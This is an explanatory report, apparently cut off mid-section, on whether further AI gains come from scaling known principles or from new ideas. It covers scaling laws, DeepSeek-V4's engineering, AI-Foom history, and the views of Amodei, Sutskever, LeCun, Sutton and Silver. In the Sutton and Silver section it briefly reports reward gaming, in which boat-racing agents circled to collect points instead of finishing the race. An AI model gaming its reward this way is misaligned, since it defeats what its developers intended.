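# Known principles plus effort and compute, or new ideas: what drives further gains in AI capability

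## What counts as a known principle, as effort and as a new idea

AI systems have improved over the past decade because developers have used more computing power (compute) and better algorithms for using it. Researchers disagree about what the next gains depend on. Some hold that the field already knows the main principles for building capable AI, so progress now depends on how much compute, data and organised engineering a developer applies to them. Others hold that something basic is missing and that only a new idea will supply it. In practice, a laboratory with a working method and another billion dollars has to decide whether to buy more chips, data and engineers for that method or pay people to look for a different one.

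Investors have recently put billions of dollars into the search for new ideas. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in an AI news publication, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion in 2026 to build world models, systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other observation. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet. The camps overlap, since OpenAI, which built its business on scaling, recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind today's standard network design, to study new designs. The investments reflect conviction more than proof, since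 according to the same article there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### The principles behind today's models

In this report, a design principle is a general idea that determines how developers build and train a whole class of AI systems. Five such principles account for most of the design and training of a leading language model.

- Neural networks trained by gradient descent. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and the numbers that set those strengths are its parameters. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error on some examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.
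- The transformer. This network design, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each word in a passage draw directly on the words before it. During training it handles a whole passage in parallel instead of word by word.
- Pre-training by prediction. In its first and broadest training stage the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, so almost anything written can serve.
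- Reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. At first people gave the rewards; increasingly a program checks whether a piece of code runs or a mathematical answer is right, which developers call RL with verifiable rewards.
- Test-time compute. The finished model spends more computation on a problem while answering it, usually by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first.

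These ideas differ a good deal in age and breadth. The first goes back to the perceptron, a learning algorithm that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, while long reasoning at test time is recent. Critics of the present approach rarely reject the whole list. Silver wants to keep neural networks and RL but drop the imitation of human text. LeCun also keeps neural networks, but wants them to predict compressed summaries of what they observe instead of raw words or pixels. So critics who say "something basic is missing" can mean different things, depending on which item they would replace.

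### How much more compute buys

The case for spending more on a known method rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the compute, data or size that went into it. The basic form is

L(C) = E + k·C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and L(C) is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions after training with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer adds, because no one can predict text perfectly. The rest, k·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant k sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

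If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

The result depends heavily on the exponent a. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and, with the irreducible loss set at 1.9, obtained a value of 0.093. They also cite a value of 0.154 from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues, but that study used different data and split text into tokens differently, so the two values are not strictly comparable.

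| Exponent a | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (worked value) | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 19% | about 1,700× |
| 0.154 (Chinchilla study) | 30% | about 90× |

All three rows show diminishing returns, because each further tenfold increase removes the same fraction of a smaller remainder. The returns never quite stop, though, which is why the same curve can make some people optimistic and others pessimistic.

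A lower loss is not the same as a new ability. Loss is an average over every token, and the formula does not predict which skills will appear at which value. Transformer describes two experiments in which networks learned by prediction, but only the first network formed a sound picture of what it was predicting. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. In a later study, researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York City almost flawlessly, but found that the internal map was full of impossible routes. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that instruction fine-tuning (further training on examples of following instructions) makes a model more useful without making its pre-training any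 more efficient.

### How much a better method is worth

Researchers compare a better method with more compute by putting both in the same unit. Suppose method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and method B needs only C/f(C) to match it. Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A. A gain of 2 means that B matches A's performance with half the compute.

Earlier work mostly treated this gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, and a little algebra shows why that matters. Let both methods follow the scaling law above with the same E, but with constants k_A and k_B and exponents a and b. Setting their reducible losses equal gives

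k_A·C^(−a) = k_B·(C/f)^(−b), and so f(C) = (k_A/k_B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain can still be large, because the loss curve is so flat that even a small reduction in loss would otherwise take much more compute. With both exponents at 0.05, a method that lowers the reducible loss by just 3.4% has the same effect as doubling compute. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. This is a scale-dependent improvement, and a test on a small model will understate it.

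The transformer seems to count as a new idea. Its main predecessor in language modelling was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a modern transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also say that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly as transformers, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

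### Effort, improvement and breakthrough

With these measures in hand it is possible to separate three things that the word "progress" tends to run together.

Engineering effort is organised work that makes a known principle work better or at larger scale. For example, engineers can train a model too big for any one chip by dividing the network's layers, or the arithmetic inside a layer, among many chips. This doesn't change the training method or the number of operations it requires, but the large run would not happen without it. Engineering effort also includes collecting data, building training tasks and running experiments.

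An incremental improvement changes the method but keeps its principle. For instance, developers have replaced the activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. Gundlach and colleagues removed such components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

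A conceptual breakthrough is a new design principle that gives models abilities earlier principles did not, or makes them improve faster with scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers is the standard example.

The boundaries between these categories are open to dispute, and where they are drawn affects the answer to the main question. One example is how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that favoured larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small models that Kaplan's team had used and the parameters it had left out of its count. The correction looks like careful engineering because it required no invention, but its benefit grows with scale, which is supposed to be a mark of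 big ideas. It is probably best to call it an incremental improvement, since the design principle did not change, but someone who sorts advances by their effect alone would classify it differently.

Reasoning models, which are trained with RL to "think longer" before they answer, are harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to such models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though their answers cost much more to produce. The switch could count as a new principle or as the application, with great effort, of decades-old RL to a transformer.

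Whether an advance counts as a new idea depends on how finely one describes the principles. The transformer was a revolution in network design, but only a refinement of "neural networks trained by gradient descent", a principle that has not fundamentally changed for decades. Anyone who claims that the principles are "already known", or who calls for a new one, therefore has to say how broadly they define a principle. Timing also makes classification harder, because a method that depends on scale may look unremarkable until someone trains a large model with it.

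### Older forms of the question

The argument predates language models. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the disagreement was about whether progress in AI consists of a few deep insights or many small ones.

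Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key ideas years early and set out to use his tools to build better tools, but his group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few key ones, and that a large community of builders and users has to accumulate them. He had made the same point more sharply ten years earlier, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted and replied to in *Re: Singularity* (1998). Hanson argued there that if half a dozen big insights made up most of AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

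Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He took human evolution as evidence that modest changes in design can have enormous effects, since a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans do things that chimpanzees cannot begin to do. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, replied that language and culture explain the difference, because they let humans accumulate discoveries. He said the dispute depends mainly on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are, and added that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

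That last remark sounds much like today's case for scaling, but Hanson's record is mixed. He had supported Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky had dismissed it, and a later assessment, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, sides with Yudkowsky. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still expected intelligence to advance through "lots of little things", though he asked for examples of big, lumpy innovations that had made a large difference to performance; the transformer is an obvious candidate.

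Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the question into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from human researchers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of that effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low for hardware, because a project can simply buy more, and for content, because a capable AI could read what humanity has already written. He found it hard to judge for algorithms, but thought it might be very low if everything else were ready and one last key insight were missing. An objection in the group's discussion was that a system would surely have read most of the internet before it reached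 human level, and so would already have used up the easy gain from content. This objection has held up well, because models now do that reading in pre-training.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) objected that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. He also showed how much the predicted growth depends on what one assumes about recalcitrance. Suppose intelligence is I and optimisation power is αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, because the easy discoveries go first, growth approaches a constant rate. We can't tell from the formula which case holds without measurements. Adding researchers or chips raises the numerator, optimisation power, while a new idea, if there is one to find, lowers the denominator, recalcitrance.

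### Three views

The first view is that known principles are enough and the remaining work is compute, data and engineering. It draws on what the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton called the Bitter Lesson, the claim that general methods backed by more computation usually beat hand-designed ones.

The second is that the current design lacks something that no amount of scaling will supply. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

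The third view is that nobody can yet tell, so a developer should scale known methods and search for new ideas at the same time. This fits the estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that there is a roughly 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at human level, still requires one or two big new ideas.

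## The case that known principles, compute and engineering are enough

People who think known principles are enough usually begin with the history of AI, and they expect its pattern to continue until AI systems can do most intellectual work.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known version of the historical argument. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have been the most effective by a large margin. His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan each project as if the amount available were fixed. With fixed compute, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from cheaper computation. Sutton's examples are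 chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names two kinds of method that seem to improve indefinitely with more compute: search, which works through possible moves or solutions, and learning.

In the essay, Sutton recommends a certain kind of idea, methods that let a machine discover things for itself instead of storing what people have discovered. He doesn't say that ideas are unimportant. He also doesn't say that the methods available at any given time are sufficient, and his own example of Go suggests that they aren't. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997 with little help from learning, but success at Go 20 years later also depended on programs that learned by playing themselves, not just on search and faster chips. Sutton doesn't think that language models are the right thing to scale.

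### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a stronger claim. He says he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, and he restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He holds that clever new techniques matter little and that only a few things matter much. From memory, he listed seven:

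1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data, which must also cover a broad range.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective (the score that training tries to improve) that keeps working at very large scale.
6. and 7. Two items about numerical stability, which means keeping the values inside the network from growing or shrinking out of control.

A developer can buy or organise the first four, but somebody has to discover the fifth, the objective. Amodei counts two objectives that work, predicting text and earning rewards in RL. His hypothesis therefore leaves room for at least one kind of discovery, even though he presents it as an argument against needing new methods.

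Amodei reports that RL now shows the same kind of gains as pre-training, with scores rising log-linearly, so that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He says other companies have published such results for mathematics contests and that Anthropic sees them across many kinds of task. Patel points out that RL has no public scaling law like the one for pre-training, so for most of those tasks the evidence is Amodei's own account.

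Amodei's main example of progress without a new principle is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. As he recalls it, GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of mostly literary text, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected a much wider sample of writing from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks RL is now going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says the aim is to give the model enough variety that it generalises, so developers need not teach it every skill.

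The example shows that broader data can matter a great deal within an existing design. But it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1. The comparison with RL is also only an analogy, because an RL developer has to build tasks and ways of scoring them, whereas the text was already on the web.

Amodei sees a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, by which he means AI systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners that can use a computer as a person does. About half of the remaining 10% covers disruptions such as a war that destroys chip factories. The other half covers technical doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He is almost certain that present methods will come to handle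 these tasks, because he already sees skills carry over from verifiable tasks to others. His guess for the actual date is much earlier than ten years, with roughly even odds of one to three years.

### Why predicting text might be enough

Amodei's list covers what to scale, but not why scaling should produce intelligence. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen offered an explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which he wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

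Gwern describes a model learning to predict text one character at a time and measures its error in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs gets down to about 5, and one that has learned English words gets to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7. The remaining gap consists of rare mistakes, such as writing that ice cream "melts" in a freezer or treating a dead character as alive. Each mistake barely affects the average; for example, always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. But a model can't eliminate these mistakes without something like common sense and reasoning, so Gwern thinks the last small reductions in error require the most intelligence.

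He admits that this argument alone never convinced him. He thought that training might need more text than exists, that models might keep absorbing surface facts without learning to reason, or that abstraction might need an entirely different network design. GPT-3 changed his mind because it used essentially the same approach as GPT-2 with 117 times as many parameters, and its error continued to fall as predicted. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not designed it to do so.

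Gwern distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks on more varied data. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind, though each part can then scale. He thought OpenAI was betting on the strong version. He also thought that recurrent networks, which include the LSTM, would probably have worked too, but with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale comparison suggests that the extra compute needed would have grown as the models improved.

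In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as TIME reported. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Later that month, as rumours circulated that OpenAI already had AGI, Altman told followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, according to Fortune (2025). The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it yet. But outsiders could not check the first statement without knowing what method Altman had in mind.

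### What the effort consists of

"Engineering" covers many kinds of work in this argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes much of its own engineering in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two language models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both use a mixture of experts, in which most of each layer consists of hundreds of small sub-networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V4-Pro therefore uses 49 billion parameters per token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion.

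The first large job is preparing the training data. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 14.8 trillion for its predecessor, V3. DeepSeek's engineers filtered out templated and automatically generated web pages, because too much of that text can make a model worse. They also added more long documents, especially scientific papers, and more text in languages other than English and Chinese.

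Training at this size was unstable. The loss would suddenly jump, and the jumps eventually came back even after engineers returned to an earlier saved state. They traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Two remedies worked, though DeepSeek says it does not yet understand why. One had the router use a slightly older copy of the network than the rest of the model did, and the other capped certain values at 10.

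Chips often fail in a large cluster, and DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. If engineers restarted every interrupted answer from the beginning during RL, short answers would be completed more often than long ones, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek instead records each token as the model produces it, so the model can resume where it stopped.

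RL also needs somewhere for models to practise. DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once. In each one, a model can run commands and edit software. The platform logs each command and its result, so that after an interruption it doesn't repeat a command that is unsafe to run twice.

Because a full-scale run is so expensive, developers test changes on a smaller scale first. DeepSeek mentions this step only briefly. It kept many components that it had already validated in order to reduce risk, and it concedes that the result is a rather complicated design. Small tests don't catch everything, however, as DeepSeek found with hyper-connections, a technique that widens the path carrying information from one layer to the next. The technique had shown promise, but training often became unstable when engineers stacked many layers. In simplified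 form, each layer does this:

X_new = B·X + (the layer's own output)

Here X is the information passing through the network and B is a small learned matrix that mixes its parallel streams. If each B stretched the signal by 10%, the signal would grow by a factor of 1.1^61, or about 335, over V4-Pro's 61 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires every entry of B to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix cannot stretch the signal, and neither can any product of such matrices, so the mixing stays stable at any depth.

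### Sorting one model's changes

The most important design change is to attention, the step in which each new token draws on every token before it. This takes a great deal of computation and memory in a long document, so V4-Pro alternates between two forms that need less. One compresses every 4 tokens into a single entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory that the previous model, V3.2, needed.

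The table sorts V4's main features using the definitions given earlier.

| Feature of V4 | What DeepSeek did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, text prediction, RL, longer reasoning | Kept them | Known principles |
| Training data | Filtered, broadened and roughly doubled it | Engineering effort |
| Recovery from failures, practice environments | Built new systems | Engineering effort |
| Fixes for sudden jumps in loss | Used an older copy for routing and capped values | Engineering effort, close to incremental improvement |
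| Compressed attention | Made long inputs much cheaper | Incremental improvement |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Made a wider information path stable | Incremental improvement |
| Muon optimizer | Replaced the rule for updating most parameters | Incremental improvement |
| Merging of specialists | Trained over ten specialist models, then taught one model to match them | Incremental improvement |

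V4 introduces no new design principle. Compressed attention comes closest, and DeepSeek calls the resulting efficiency gain a breakthrough, but the technique makes an existing operation more efficient without replacing it. This fits what Amodei told Patel, that longer contexts are an engineering problem, largely one of storing and moving the attention memory. V4 doesn't fully solve that problem, since its accuracy at retrieving information declines visibly beyond 128,000 tokens.

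V4 also gives a rough idea of how much this work helps. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek compared the two V4 models with V3.2, which is the same size as V3, before any of the three had its final training.

| Test (score in %) | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
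|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with perhaps three-quarters of the pre-training compute, so better data and methods must account for the gain. It did worse on some mathematics and programming tests. V4-Pro, which has much the same design as V4-Flash, used about four times as much compute. It scored nearly twice as high as V4-Flash on factual recall, but only 2.4 points higher on programming. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and they don't separate the effects of data, design and training.

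DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models from other companies by three to six months on reasoning tests. Known principles and hard work were evidently enough to bring it that close. But following an approach that others have shown to work is easier than extending it, so this is weaker evidence about how far the same principles can go.

### What follows for safety

In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system "prosaic AGI". If AGI might be prosaic, researchers can already use existing neural networks and reinforcement learning to study how to align it, meaning how to get it to do what its developers intend, without waiting for a theory of intelligence. This argument requires only that prosaic AGI be a realistic possibility.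 That possibility also makes the work more urgent, because AGI that needs no new insight could arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare.

Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute rest on a similar premise. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This makes sense if compute is a fair guide to capability, as it probably is when developers use similar methods. By the rough estimate above, V4-Pro's pre-training falls just under the threshold, although the rule also counts later training. But better methods can give similar capability for less compute, as V4-Flash shows, and a major new idea could suddenly make compute a less reliable guide.

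### Does past success show that the method will suffice?

The evidence for continued improvement is better than the evidence that improvement will reach AGI. Gwern's essay makes the difference plain. He used a published formula for GPT-3's loss,

L = 2.57·C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations). GPT-3's 3,640 units give a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute would give 1.24. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it can't hold forever, but it made a definite forecast. When Gwern asked himself what a model with that lower loss would be able to do, he replied that he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

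Sceptics made forecasts too. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from the GPT-3 period, accepted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models. It predicted that the models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of this. That forecast was wrong, at least for mathematics. V4-Pro scored 95.2% on problems from a February 2026 mathematics tournament. V4 also earned full marks on the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard university competition, using a lot of compute and a program to check its proofs.

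The implications for scaling are less obvious. When V4-Pro answered the tournament problems without its long reasoning stage, it scored only 31.7%. DeepSeek trained the two modes differently, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of reasoning time alone, but it suggests that a larger text predictor was not enough and that much of the performance came from RL and test-time compute. Amodei can reply that RL was on his list from the start. However, a fair test has to fix the list of principles in advance. If any objective that scales counts as part of the hypothesis, the discovery of another one would count as a success for it too, even if that discovery were exactly the kind of new idea that critics say is missing.

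Amodei's forecasts deserve some weight. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that the forecast was right, but he had expected a system that good to automate large parts of office work, and it had not. So even an accurate forecast of ability can mislead people about its practical value.

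Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if Amodei believed his own timeline. Amodei answered that he was less sure how soon revenue would follow. Companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead, and if he bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute and was wrong by a year, Anthropic would go bankrupt. The answer is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's spending weak evidence of how confident he is in the technology.

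The historical evidence is thinnest for tasks whose results are hard to check, which is where Amodei still has doubts. Success is fairly easy to judge in all four of Sutton's examples, because a program wins or loses at chess and Go, and people can check a transcript or the label on a photograph. Patel argued that the emphasis on verifiable tasks suggests that the models don't generalise as people do. Amodei replied that skills already carry over to a substantial degree, but he gave no figures. DeepSeek is trying an engineering solution for tasks with no simple check. It has the model grade answers against written criteria and uses RL to make it a better judge. DeepSeek says this works well with few human ratings, but its report does not show how much the method adds by itself, and a model that grades its own kind of work may overlook the same errors as the model it is training.

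## The case that a new idea is needed

Today's models need far more practice than people do to learn some skills. Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet its cars still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason, according to the publication Transformer.

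Critics of the present approach usually start from a gap like this one, which shows only that an ability is missing now. To show that AI needs a new design principle, they must also argue that more compute, data and engineering won't supply the ability under the current principles. The best-known critics argue this in different ways, and some of their remedies conflict.

### Sutskever: models generalise worse than people

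Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to scale up neural networks. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. With training runs already so large, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. He still expects gains from scaling, but doubts that scaling up another hundredfold would transform what models can do.

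Sutskever thinks the missing ability is generalisation, which is applying what one has learned to unpractised situations. He compared two students who both do well in programming contests, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them so heavily on contest-like problems. This would explain why a model can do very well on a test but, in ordinary use, fix one bug by introducing another.

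Sutskever argues for a new principle on the grounds that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. He infers that the brain has a better general way of learning, beyond its inborn talent for skills such as seeing and walking. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, is less sure. He told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in a human world. Even if Sutskever is right about the brain and a better method exists, current methods might still reach the same abilities less efficiently. He has not published the method he has in mind, so outsiders can't test it.

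According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he also agrees with Patel that continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from new experience once a system is in use, is a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei is more optimistic about solving it.

### LeCun: predict the gist instead of the detail

Yann LeCun objects to making models predict every word, as language models do, or every pixel, because this uses computation on details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. He wants models to predict a compressed description of what happens next, and he designed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) to do this.

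1. Divide a clip into a part the network receives, x, and a part it must predict, y, such as the next second.
2. An encoder network turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, that describes the scene. A second encoder turns y into s_y.
3. A predictor network takes s_x and estimates s_y. In a robot, it also takes the action the robot is about to perform.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and s_y. No network ever has to redraw the missing frames.

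Without a safeguard, both encoders can learn to produce the same numbers for every scene, which makes the error zero but the description useless. A common safeguard is to make the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first instead of training it directly.

A trained predictor also allows planning. The system encodes a picture of the goal, estimates where different sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal. It takes the first action, then repeats the process from a new image. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, moved objects on command that it had not seen before. LeCun and his colleagues want to add a second system that acts, learns from the results and applies the lessons elsewhere. In theory the combination could also plan abstract projects, such as entering a new market, but planning with world models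 has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks.

LeCun's best-known argument that language models can't do this concerns errors. Suppose each token has a probability e of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. But the formula assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. Reasoning models do correct some of them, as V4-Pro's mathematics scores suggest, so the formula doesn't establish a limit.

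A better argument is that text leaves out much of what people learn by acting. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) makes this argument in the embodied AI chapter of its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). An agent that acts can test what causes what, whereas one that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things go together. This supports LeCun's plan to include a system that acts, but it also means that watching video wouldn't be enough. AAAI concedes that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes. It also sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots and suggests that researchers may already have most of the building blocks.

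### Sutton and Silver: learn from experience instead of human text

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Rich Sutton and David Silver argue that a system can become competent by imitating people but can't get far beyond human knowledge that way. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a change in someone's health, instead of from a person's opinion of an answer.

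Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of the main methods for this, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from each situation s. After an action brings reward r and leads to situation s′, the learner updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose a chess program values a position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.7, with no immediate reward. If α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the first estimate rises to 0.52. The program can learn this way after every move, without a teacher to tell it the right move.

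Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, rejects language models, the systems that have gained most from scale. His essay favours methods that let a machine discover things for itself, whereas a language model starts with an enormous amount of knowledge that people have already discovered. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but he expects them to run into the limits of human data and be overtaken by systems that learn from experience. If so, language models would become another example of the bitter lesson, because their developers relied on human knowledge. He also complained that a language model learns what a person would say, while an agent with a goal can find out what actually happens.

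*Welcome to the Era of Experience* uses the history of science to argue that there is a limit to what AI can learn by imitating people. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To go beyond the ideas of its time, either system would have had to make predictions and test them against the world. This argument is strong against imitation alone but weaker against current models, because RL with verifiable rewards already trains them on the results of their own attempts. *Transformer* notes that most of what these models know still comes from pre-training on human data, and that this kind of RL refines how they reason with it. Nobody has shown how much such refinement can improve them.

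Silver's main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that beat the leading chess engine Stockfish without studying any human games. His start-up is betting that the same way of learning can produce superintelligence. Chess is an unusually easy case, though, because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules always determine who won. It can be hard to decide what to reward outside games, and even in some games. OpenAI once trained agents to race boats in a game, and they drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Learning from experience can also take an enormous amount of it, as Waymo's mileage suggests. Sutton and Silver would change what a system learns from, but they would still need something like Sutskever's missing principle to make it learn quickly.

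### Marcus and the neurosymbolic researchers: explicit symbols and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols, such as the x in a rule that holds for every x. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. Every training example was an even number, so the last digit was always 0. When the network received 1111, it tended to output 1110. A person would see that the rule is "output equals input", but the network had learned each output digit separately, and no example had required the last one to be 1.

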